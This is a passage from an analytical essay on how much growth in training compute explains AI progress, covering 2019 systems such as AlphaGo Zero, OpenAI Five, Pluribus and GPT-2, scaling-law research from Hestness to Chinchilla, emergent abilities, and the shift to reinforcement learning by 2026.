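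Training compute has grown partly because developers use more chips and partly because they train for longer. The length of the largest training runs has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and Epoch AI credits longer runs with about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. But a run of more than about nine months is usually a mistake, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods and finish with a better model. Epoch AI expects the largest runs to reach this limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, growth in compute would fall from five times a year to about 3.6 times, unless developers added chips faster.

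The final limit is money. In 2018 OpenAI saw plenty of room for growth within the $1 trillion a year that the world spent on hardware of every kind. Eight years later, capital spending on AI alone is approaching that sum. Epoch AI thinks a further acceleration in building would require dramatic changes in the economy. Without that acceleration, companies can keep raising their spending for some time, but not by 3.5 times a year. If they stopped raising it, compute would grow only as fast as chips become cheaper. At the current rate, it would double every 1.7 years, close to the pace OpenAI measured for the half-century before 2012.

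## The systems cited as evidence in 2019, and what their successors do

To argue that the growth in training compute was worthwhile, OpenAI pointed to the resulting systems, which played games, controlled a robot hand and wrote text. Like a medical case report, each demonstration can prove that a result is possible, but it can't prove what caused the result without a similar case that lacked the supposed cause. Its value as evidence about compute therefore depends on its details, especially what people built into the system and what they tested it against.

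### Go, chess and shogi

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 without studying any human games. Its neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move (p) and an estimate of who will win (v). Before each move, the program uses the network to guide a search through 1,600 simulated continuations. The search arrives at its own move probabilities (π), which are usually better than the network's. When the game ends, the program records the winner as z, which is +1 or −1. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

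l = (z − v)² − Σ π ln p + c‖θ‖²

The first term shrinks as the network gets better at predicting the winner, and the second shrinks as its move probabilities get closer to those of the search. The third penalizes very large parameters. A better network makes the search stronger, and a stronger search gives the network a better target, so the program can keep improving as long as it has compute to play more games.

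Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that, after three days of training and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. They then trained a network with twice as many blocks of layers for 40 days. It won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online.

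The same paper includes an experiment that says more about causes than the matches do. Its results are in Elo points, a rating scale on which a player who is d points ahead should win a share of games equal to

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

DeepMind trained four network designs on the same set of games. A newer type of layer added over 600 Elo points, and merging two separate networks into one added about another 600. A 600-point lead means winning about 97% of games. Together, the two design changes added roughly 1,200 points, close to the 1,446-point gap between the program that beat Lee Sedol and the finished AlphaGo Zero. However, the four networks learned from games that had already taken AlphaGo Zero a lot of compute to produce. DeepMind (2017) credited the program's power and efficiency mostly to the change of algorithm.

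Compute also mattered during play. AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with five seconds of search per move.

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and to shogi, or Japanese chess. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used 5,000 TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) to generate games and 64 newer ones to train on them. After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a champion chess program with many hand-tuned rules. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew the other 72. It also won 90 of 100 games against the champion shogi program Elmo. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network could pick out the moves worth considering.

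*Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game player could be both general and strong. It was general in a limited sense, since DeepMind gave it the rules and trained a separate network for each game, so the network that played chess could not play Go. As Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days* points out, Go also lacks the messiness of most practical problems, and its players can see the whole state of the game.

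### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a game with hidden information, in which two teams of five characters, called heroes, fight on a map that each team can see only in part. OpenAI Five took around 20,000 actions in a game of about 45 minutes, compared with about 80 moves in a game of chess and 150 in Go. At a typical step it had between 8,000 and 80,000 actions to choose from.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes training a standard type of network with a memory at very large scale, using an existing learning algorithm. Such long games had seemed to need new methods of planning. The network had 159 million parameters. It trained for 180 days, spread over ten months, with up to 1,536 GPUs computing the updates, and used about 770 petaflop/s-days. During training, it played 80% of its games against its current self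 and the rest against older versions. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none.

The match used a restricted version of the game. OpenAI Five could handle only 17 of the 117 heroes, and the rules excluded items that let one player control several units. Hand-written scripts decided which items to buy and in what order to learn abilities. The program received the state of the game as lists of numbers, so it didn't have to interpret a screen or click to find information. The team also wrote a reward formula that gave credit for actions such as collecting resources, and found that these extra signals were important for training.

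A few days later, OpenAI let the public play against the system, which won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. In 3,140 of those wins the human team had quit. Leaving these out gives

4,075 ÷ 4,117 ≈ 99.0%

so the high score does not depend on how OpenAI counted abandoned games. But 29 teams did find ways to win.

The most useful evidence about compute came out in December 2019, after the Microsoft deal. OpenAI had trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final versions of the network and the game. Training Rerun took about 150 petaflop/s-days, a fifth of what OpenAI Five had used, and Rerun won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. OpenAI Five had spent most of its training on earlier versions of the game and the network, which the team changed more than twenty times.

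Rerun shows that the headline total of 770 petaflop/s-days greatly overstates how much compute the skill required. OpenAI may still have needed the first run, because some of that compute went into learning which design to use. This is a good example of Sutskever's 2017 argument that large-scale compute helps researchers find the right algorithms.

Berner and colleagues also measured the benefit of adding chips. Early in training, processing eight times as much game data in each update brought the program to a given level about 2.5 times sooner. Total compute for the same skill therefore rose by a factor of

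8 ÷ 2.5 = 3.2

They thought the benefit might increase later in training, when the problem becomes harder. Fresh data mattered more than the amount of compute in these experiments. Learning slowed substantially when the data were only a few minutes old, and took about twice as long when the program used each piece of data two or three times.

### AlphaStar and the robot hand

DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a war game in which players build an economy and command hundreds of units in real time. When Brockman made his argument in July 2019, the known version had beaten two professionals that January (KDnuggets, *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players*, 2019). A stronger version followed in October. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained 12 agents for 44 days on 32 TPUs each (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent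 reinforcement learning*). The best of them reached the game's highest league and outranked 99.8% of ranked players. According to DeepMind (2019), the agents played on the official server, with the same maps and conditions as people.

AlphaStar relied much more on human players than AlphaZero did. It first learned to imitate recorded human games, and imitation alone put it above 84% of players. DeepMind also ran smaller tests on a rating scale where a player that never acts scores zero. An agent trained without human data scored 149, and one that used human data in every way DeepMind had devised scored 1,540. At the scale of these tests, more compute was no substitute for human examples, because a program trying actions at random almost never finds a complete strategy.

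Another problem was that a program trained by ordinary self-play can cycle through strategies, learning one that beats its last but loses to an older one it has forgotten. DeepMind addressed this with a league of opponents, some of which trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents. The league was a new idea as well as a use for more compute. DeepMind tested AlphaStar under anonymous accounts, so the results don't show whether people who played it repeatedly could have learned to beat it.

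OpenAI applied reinforcement learning to robotics as well as games. The robotics entry on Brockman's list was a 2018 robot hand that could turn a block to a requested position. In October 2019, three months after his post, OpenAI showed the same type of hand solving a Rubik's Cube. An ordinary program worked out which faces to turn. The neural network had learned the hard part for a robot, which was turning them with five fingers without dropping the cube.

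In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained the network entirely in simulation, on 64 GPUs and 920 other machines, for the equivalent of about 13,000 years. Because no simulation matches a real cube exactly, their method, automatic domain randomization, varies the simulated physics over a range that widens as training goes on. A network that works across enough of these variations can also work on the real cube.

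The hand was far less reliable than the game-playing systems:

| How the system read the cube's faces | Half of a full scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors inside the cube | 6 of 10 trials | 2 of 10 trials |
| Cameras only | 2 of 10 trials | 0 of 10 trials |

Two successes in ten trials are consistent with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%. Even in the camera trials, the researchers cut a notch in each centre sticker so that the system could determine how far a face had turned, and a separate motion-capture system tracked the fingertips.

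The simpler block task gives a rough idea of how much the method and the scale each contributed. With the same training time and settings, the hand averaged 2.7 successful turns in a row after training with variations chosen by people, and 13.3 after training with variations generated automatically. Much longer and larger training raised the average to 32. The automatic method therefore multiplied the result by about five, and the longer training multiplied it by about 2.4, though the researchers also changed the network during that training. Each version had only ten trials, so both ratios are very uncertain.

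The network also adapted to the cube it was holding. In simulation, its first flip of a cube was the slowest, and practice made it about 1.6 seconds faster. When the researchers disabled a joint, it slowed down and then recovered. Chollet's critics needed to show that expensive training can produce a system that learns quickly afterwards, and this was a small example.

### GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word, using 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web documents. OpenAI chose the pages by following links that Reddit users had rated well. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) describes the model as "a direct scale-up" of the earlier GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and data.

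Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, then tested GPT-2 on tasks for which they had not trained it. They put the request into the text itself. To get a summary, for example, they added "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") to the end of an article and let the model continue. On eight standard tests of predicting text, GPT-2 set seven records. Its results on other tasks varied widely:

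| Task | GPT-2 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | 70.7% | 63.7% previous record; over 92% people |
| Supplying the last word of a passage | 63.2% | 59.2% previous record; over 95% people |
| Answering questions about a text (F1 score) | 55 | 89 people |
| Translating French into English (BLEU score) | 11.5 | 33.5 best system trained without matched translations |
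| Answering factual questions | 4.1% | 30–50% systems that look up documents |
| Summarising news (average ROUGE score) | 21.4 | 21.0 three random sentences from the article |

GPT-2 by itself scored 52.7% at predicting the last word of a passage. It beat the old record only after the researchers added a filter that ruled out very common words as answers. But the old record came from a system that could choose only words already in the passage. The best earlier score without that restriction was 19%, so GPT-2's improvement was larger than the table suggests.

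GPT-2's translation score was low, but it surprised the researchers because they had removed pages in other languages from the training text. Only about 10 megabytes of French remained. GPT-2 had learned some translation from the occasional French phrases quoted in English pages.

GPT-2 is also the best evidence about scale among the 2019 systems, because OpenAI trained four models of different sizes on the same text. Accuracy at supplying the last word of a passage rose from 46.0% for the smallest model to 63.2% for the largest. The smallest model answered no more than 1% of factual questions correctly, which is the score of a program that always gives the most common answer to each type of question. The largest answered 5.3 times as many correctly. All four would have benefited from more training.

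GPT-2's writing was uneven. OpenAI said that it usually took a few tries to get a good passage, that about half the attempts on familiar subjects were reasonable, and that the model sometimes described fires burning under water. Radford and colleagues called its performance on tasks it had not been trained for "far from use-able" in practice. GPT-2 would have ranked last among the systems cited in 2019 on how well it did its job, but it was the only one in which a single network did many different tasks, and OpenAI was trying to build general ability.

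### What a demonstration can establish

By April 2019, OpenAI had used a known method at a larger scale to solve a problem that seemed to need new ideas. That single success refuted the claim that standard reinforcement learning would always fail in games with hidden information and 20,000 steps. It also makes it more likely that other apparent gaps in the methods of 2019 were really shortages of compute, which is the strongest support such cases give Brockman's argument.

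The cases are much weaker evidence about how often scaling works. Brockman listed one advance a year, and developers rarely announce large training runs that fail. If ten laboratories each tried a large run and nine got nothing, a list of advances would show one success and no failures. The published papers contain a few hints of what went wrong. Berner and colleagues mention many failed attempts to carry OpenAI Five's training over to a changed network, and Akkaya and colleagues gave up on a vision system with memory because they couldn't train it well enough in the time they had.

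Results on these tasks are also hard to generalise to ordinary work. Berner and colleagues expected their methods to solve any zero-sum game between two teams that a developer could simulate hundreds of thousands of times in parallel. Hardly any jobs meet those conditions. Engineers also had to write the rewards, the simulator and the format of the network's input for each new task. OpenAI had acknowledged this manual engineering in July 2019.

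### Important results that took little compute

OpenAI's own analysis of training compute included results that had cost almost nothing to produce. "Massive compute is certainly not a requirement to produce important results," OpenAI wrote, and it gave these estimates:

| Result | Date | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, which learned simple video games | 2013 | 0.000027 |
| Word2Vec, which represents words as lists of numbers | October 2013 | Under 0.00045 |
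| Variational autoencoders, a way to generate images and other data | December 2013 | Under 0.0000055 |
| Generative adversarial networks, another such method | June 2014 | Under 0.006 |
| Attention, which lets a translation system focus on the relevant words | September 2014 | 0.018 |
| Adam, a procedure for adjusting a network's parameters | December 2014 | Under 0.0007 |
| The Transformer, a network design built on attention | June 2017 | 0.089 |

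DQN, DeepMind's program for playing Atari games, is the "simple video games" entry on Brockman's list of yearly advances. It used about 1/200 of the compute of AlexNet, the previous entry, so compute did not rise with every advance on the list.

The systems that used the most compute also depended on results that had needed little. GPT-2 is a Transformer, and OpenAI used Adam to train OpenAI Five, which took about 8,700 times as much compute as the Transformer's original demonstration. The estimates leave out any failed experiments that came first, so they understate the compute needed for the inventions, but a university laboratory could still have afforded most of this work.

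A supporter of scaling can reply that the Transformer was cheap to invent but became so important because it keeps improving as developers enlarge it. That is true, and it means that good ideas and large-scale compute are both needed, since an organisation that bought computers and stopped looking for ideas would have had no Transformer to scale up.

The poker program Pluribus was a more direct challenge, because it appeared in July 2019, the same month as the Microsoft deal. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* reports that its basic strategy was computed in eight days on one 64-core server, for about $144 in cloud computing. Pluribus then beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. According to Carnegie Mellon University, it played 10,000 hands against 13 professionals, five at a time. Two other professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies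 of it.

Pluribus also started from random play and improved by playing against itself. After each practice hand, it calculated how much better it would have done with each action it had not taken, and added the difference to a running total for that action, called regret. It then chose actions with high regret more often. During a real game, it searched for a better strategy for its current situation, looking only a few moves ahead.

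Its predecessor, Libratus, which played against one opponent at a time, had needed about 15 million core-hours of computing, according to Fortune (2019). Fortune's figure for Pluribus, 128,400 core-hours, is about ten times too high, since 64 cores running for eight days give

64 × 8 × 24 = 12,288 core-hours

Pluribus used about 1,200 times less computing than Libratus, for a harder version of poker. Facebook AI, which developed Pluribus with Carnegie Mellon, attributes the reduction to better algorithms for search and self-play.

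Much of the reduction in compute came from knowledge of poker. The designers had Pluribus treat similar hands as identical when planning ahead and consider at most 14 bet sizes at a time, although the rules allow thousands. These shortcuts would not help a system write an essay. Pluribus shows that superhuman play in a complex game with hidden information does not require massive compute, but a system that can do many kinds of work might still require it, and whether it does was the question that mattered to OpenAI.

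### What general-purpose models do in late 2026

The leading models of 2026 descend from systems like GPT-2, though developers now also train them with reinforcement learning, the method used to train the game-playing programs. Their best results are in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of open questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The expert committee that accepted the proof said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work the proof builds on.

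GPT-2 could not reliably answer simple factual questions, but in November OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, 2026). One solution is a method for linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of limits, such as the cheapest way to supply a chain of shops. The number of arithmetic steps the method needs does not depend on how many digits the numbers in the problem have.

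Proofs suit these models because a computer can check the answer. Paid work is a broader test and is closer to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic (2026) reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%.

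That is a sixteenfold improvement in about a year, but the model still fell short of the professionals on most projects, so it did not meet the Charter's standard. The index also covers only work that a person can do remotely at a computer, so it doesn't measure performance in manual jobs.

Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six recent models on the organisation's own work. None met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Staff graded the work by hand, and Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

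Epoch AI tested only a few tasks from one organisation, and its staff were judging possible replacements for themselves. But the weaknesses it describes are plausible. A program can check a proof, but not which finding in a report matters most. This may be why the same generation of models can settle famous conjectures and still do research that Epoch AI would not accept from an employee.

Despite these shortfalls, the people who bet on scaling in 2019 were right about the outcome. One family of neural networks now does a large range of intellectual work, seven years after an early model in that family described fires under water. It is much harder to say how much of this progress was due to compute, because developers also selected training text more carefully, rewarded correct answers to problems that a computer can check, let models reason at length before answering, and gave them software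 for keeping notes and using tools.

In the notation of the first section, the record contains two values, P(C₂₀₁₉, A₂₀₁₉) and P(C₂₀₂₆, A₂₀₂₆). Testing whether compute was sufficient would require measuring P(C₂₀₂₆, A₂₀₁₉), the performance of GPT-2's methods with a 2026 budget. Testing whether it was necessary would require knowing how far the best algorithms could get with 2019 compute. No developer has reported spending a 2026 budget on 2019 methods, and none has a commercial reason to.

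## Experiments that vary the scale of a model

Researchers can measure the effect of extra compute directly on small models. They train many networks of one design that differ only in parameters, data or compute, then plot the loss of each. If the points fall on a smooth curve, the researchers fit a formula to it and use it to predict the loss of a model too expensive to train more than once. Because the method stays fixed, these experiments isolate the effect of scale, which a demonstration such as OpenAI Five can't do. The risk is that the curve may not continue beyond the range of models used to fit it.

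The curve is usually a power law:

L(x) = L∞ + a × x^(−α)

Here x is the quantity that grows, and α sets how steeply the loss falls. L∞ is the loss that would remain at any scale, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Multiplying x by ten multiplies the loss above L∞ by 10^(−α). Different experiments give different slopes, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such a law as a local description of the data rather than a universal theorem.

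### What researchers had measured by 2019

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu published a study of this kind in 2017, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, which OpenAI could have cited in 2019. They tested translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. They cut each training set into pieces that roughly doubled in size, starting at about 0.1% of the whole, and searched for the best network for each piece. The work took about 50 years of GPU time.

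Error fell as a power law of the amount of data in all four fields, with α between 0.07 and 0.35. Ten times the data therefore cut the error by between 15% and 55%, depending on the task. Real networks gained much less from extra data than earlier theory had predicted, since it mostly put α at 0.5 or 1.

Hestness and colleagues also found that a better network design lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. At first sight this favours scale over ideas, because a design helps once while more data keeps helping. But the flatter the curve, the more data a good idea is worth. With α at 0.07, a design that cuts the error by 10% does as much as

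(1 ÷ 0.9)^(1 ÷ 0.07) ≈ 4.5

times the data. A small exponent makes ideas valuable, for the same reason that it makes scale expensive.

In December 2018 Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI studied how many chips can usefully share one training run. Adding chips lets a program process a larger batch of examples before each update to the parameters. Larger batches give a more accurate update, but at some point the update is accurate enough and further examples are mostly wasted. If S is the number of updates and E the number of examples needed to reach a given loss, then

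(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

The "critical batch size" is the minimum number of examples (E_min) divided by the minimum number of updates (S_min). A run at that batch size takes twice the minimum of each. Quadrupling the batch from there cuts the number of updates from 2 to 1.25 times the minimum but raises the number of examples from 2 to 5 times the minimum. The run finishes 1.6 times as fast and uses 2.5 times the compute.

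The useful batch size grows as a model improves. In the language models that Kaplan and McCandlish later studied, it doubled for every 13% fall in loss. This supports OpenAI's expectation that it could use ever larger clusters for a single run, but it doesn't show how much better the model would become.

Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues came closer to that question in September 2019, two months after the Microsoft deal. In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, they pointed out that earlier studies had found power laws in the amount of data but could not predict how well a particular model would do. They fitted a single function of model size and data size to small runs and used it to predict the error of larger ones. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), which also describes this work, reports accurate predictions for vision and language tasks.

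### The 2020 formula and Recht's objection

OpenAI published its own experiments in January 2020. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and predicts. They counted parameters without the tables that turn tokens into numbers, because this gave cleaner curves. They found one power law for size, one for data and one for compute:

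L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ ÷ C)^0.050

The loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days, divided optimally between a larger network and more data. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, a cut of 11%.

The shape of the network hardly mattered. A network with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design when both had about the same number of parameters. The type of network did matter, because an older type with a built-in memory predicted words late in a passage less well than the Transformer did. The formula therefore describes how more compute improves performance given that the Transformer already exists.

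It also allows a test of an objection that Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, raised in 2019. He argued that adding compute brings diminishing returns. The formula gives these losses:

| Training compute (petaflop/s-days) | Predicted loss | Fall since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | |
| 10 | 2.37 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 0.23 |
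| 10,000 | 1.68 | 0.20 |

Recht was right that the returns diminish. Each row uses ten times as much compute as the last for a smaller improvement, and halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. Kaplan and colleagues also concluded from their power laws that "there are diminishing returns with increasing scale".

They were still optimistic, for two reasons. First, the returns were predictable. They saw no sign of the curve bending over eight orders of magnitude of compute, so a developer could estimate the loss of a large run before paying for it. Second, a small fall in loss may matter a great deal. If the floor, L∞, is 1.5, a fall from 1.88 to 1.68 cuts the reducible part of the loss by more than half, from 0.38 to 0.18.

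Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no theory to explain their formulas and so could not say when to trust them. Two of the formulas also contradicted each other at larger scales, because the predicted loss eventually fell below what the available data should allow. They estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, and expected the formulas to fail at or before that point. The largest known run, for Grok 4, used nearly 6 million petaflop/s-days, so the 2020 formulas can't predict how 2019 methods would perform with modern amounts of compute.

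### GPT-3, and what it got wrong

GPT-3 was the first large test of the formula. Training it took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, for which the formula predicts a loss of 1.76. OpenAI measured about 1.73. The training text had changed since the experiments, so the close agreement is partly luck, but the trend had continued well past the amounts of compute those experiments had used.

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, also showed how the lower loss affected performance on specific tasks. The researchers put a few worked examples in the prompt and had the model continue the text, with no further training. GPT-3 correctly predicted the last word of a passage 86.4% of the time, compared with 63.2% for GPT-2. It got every two-digit addition right and about 80% of three-digit ones, but only about a tenth of five-digit ones. On a test of whether a word has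 the same meaning in two sentences, it did no better than guessing. These results convinced the writer Gwern Branwen, among others, that further scaling would bring much more improvement.

GPT-3 was also badly proportioned. Kaplan and colleagues had advised spending extra compute mostly on size, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and data as C^0.27. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, this advice led developers to build very large models such as GPT-3. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind tested it by training more than 400 models, and concluded that size and data should grow at about the same rate. For 100 times the compute, the two rules give very different plans:

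| Rule | Parameters | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 29 times as many | 3.5 times as much |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | About 10 times as many | About 10 times as much |

Hoffmann's group then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times the parameters and less than a quarter of the data. Chinchilla was better on nearly every test. On a large set of exam questions, it scored 67.5%, compared with Gopher's 60%.

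Their formula separates the two shortages:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the size term is 0.06 and the data term is 0.25. By this estimate, having too little data added about four times as much to GPT-3's loss as having too small a network. Researchers who refitted the same results in 2024 got different constants and a smaller ratio, though the data term was still larger.

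*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces much of the disagreement between the two groups to the parameters that Kaplan's group left out of its count. Those parameters are a large share of a small network but a tiny share of a large one, so leaving them out distorts the slope among small models. The mistake affected the largest language models for two years, and it shows that scaling laws can predict the next model's loss quite well and still be a poor guide to how to build it.

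Hoffmann's formula also gives the best available estimate of what old methods would achieve with modern amounts of compute. A run with as much compute as Grok 4's, divided optimally between model size and data, would use around 700 billion parameters and 120 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss is about 1.78, against 2.00 for GPT-3. The formula's minimum loss is 1.69, so the run would close nearly three quarters of the gap between GPT-3 and that minimum. This calculation extrapolates the formula by three orders of magnitude in compute and assumes that enough good text exists, which the next section examines. Even if the prediction is right, nobody knows what a model with a loss of 1.78 could do.

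### From loss to abilities

A model can learn arithmetic without any visible effect on its loss, because loss is an average over every token in a text and most tokens can be predicted without reasoning. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and training raises the probability a model gives to the right answer from 1% to 90%. The loss on that token falls by ln 90, or 4.5, but the average falls by only 0.0045. This is smaller than the random variation of about 0.02 that Kaplan and colleagues found in their losses from one run to the next.

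"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) suggested that smooth gains in loss might hide sudden changes in ability, just as steady economic growth gives no sign of the particular inventions behind it. GPT-3 soon provided an example. The version with 13 billion parameters got fewer than 10% of three-digit additions right, and the full model got about 80%. According to the 2020 paper's formula, the extra compute should have lowered the loss by about 12%.

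In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, collected dozens of examples of abilities that small models lacked and larger ones had, so that nobody could have predicted them by extending the small models' results. They called these abilities "emergent". If such jumps are common, critics in the 2019 dispute can't conclude from a weak model that a larger one will also be weak. Enthusiasts lose some of their evidence too, because they can't name the scale at which a missing ability will appear.

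Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that the jumps come mostly from the way researchers mark the answers. A sum counts as right only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, it gets a ten-digit answer right with probability p¹⁰:

| Digits right | Ten-digit answers right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

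The values in the left column could rise smoothly while those in the right column seem to jump. When Schaeffer's group scored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how close each answer was to the correct one, the improvement with scale looked much more gradual.

Many of the sudden jumps in ability seen as models get larger result from how the tests are scored. Knowing this helps developers who want to forecast a model's abilities. OpenAI used a measure that gives credit for gradual progress to predict GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. The scoring explanation matters less to people who use a model, because an ability that is useful only when nearly perfect will seem to arrive suddenly even if it improved smoothly. For example, a payroll program that gets 90% of the digits right is useless.

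Researchers also can't extend a smooth curve for an ability until they have thought of the ability, built a test for it and found a trace of it in small models. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment on a chart of OpenAI's losses that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. Six years of scaling laws have not changed that. They support the 2019 argument's claim that more compute gives better results, but they don't show where on the curve AGI would appear.

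### The slowdown of 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, then called Orion, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5.

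*GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a conversation among OpenAI staff, quotes one of them as saying that each whole number in the GPT series stood for 100 times more compute. The half step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 would then be a factor of ten, for which the 2020 formula predicts an 11% lower loss. Customers who expected another leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 were disappointed, though the scaling laws might have led them to expect this result.

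According to Don't Worry About the Vase, figures that OpenAI released in November 2026 show that its models' pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, whose loss was close to that of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. GPT-4.5's larger training run had therefore worked, at least as measured by loss. OpenAI then went back to models that predicted text less well, probably because GPT-4.5 was expensive to run and the company had found a cheaper way to improve its models.

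### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

The cheaper way to improve models was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which taught pretrained models to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first prominent example. This method gave developers two more ways to use compute. They could do more reinforcement learning, or let the model reason for longer each time someone used it.

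Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored much higher on an index of capabilities, at 149 compared with 127. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures at about the time models like o3 appeared. Progress continued at its old pace on the fourth, a programming contest in which a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at that kind of task. If so, reinforcement learning helps most with the kinds of task it covers.

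Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning was an inefficient way to use compute. In pretraining, a model learns something from every token of text. In reinforcement learning, it may write ten thousand tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. From charts that OpenAI had published for its reasoning models, Ord found that raising a test score from about 20% to about 80% took roughly 100 times more compute for the models' answers, or roughly 10,000 times more for reinforcement learning. He estimated that developers would have to increase reinforcement learning compute about a millionfold to match the improvement that 100 times more pretraining compute had once produced.

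The gain from a tenfold increase in the compute used to produce answers varies a lot from test to test. Ord's reading of the charts gives a gain of 30 points per tenfold increase. On the first version of Chollet's puzzles, o3 gained only about 5 points per tenfold increase, starting from a much higher score.

A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over a billion users, but pays for long reasoning again with every question. Long reasoning is therefore affordable for work on a famous conjecture but expensive for routine office work. Ord's figures are thus evidence against the idea that longer reasoning can replace better training in ordinary jobs.

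His comparison leaves out how small reinforcement learning was when it began. When reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total bill by only 9%, but once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase multiplies the bill by 5.5. A reader of *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggested that recent fast progress came from reinforcement learning catching up in this way. If so, it was a one-time gain that moved the longer trend forward by less than a year.

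The history of the leading companies fits a one-time gain fairly well. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, begun in 2024, observes that OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Neither company's rate has doubled again. On this reading, each company got one lasting speedup when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's later increase needs no separate explanation, such as AI systems helping to build their successors.

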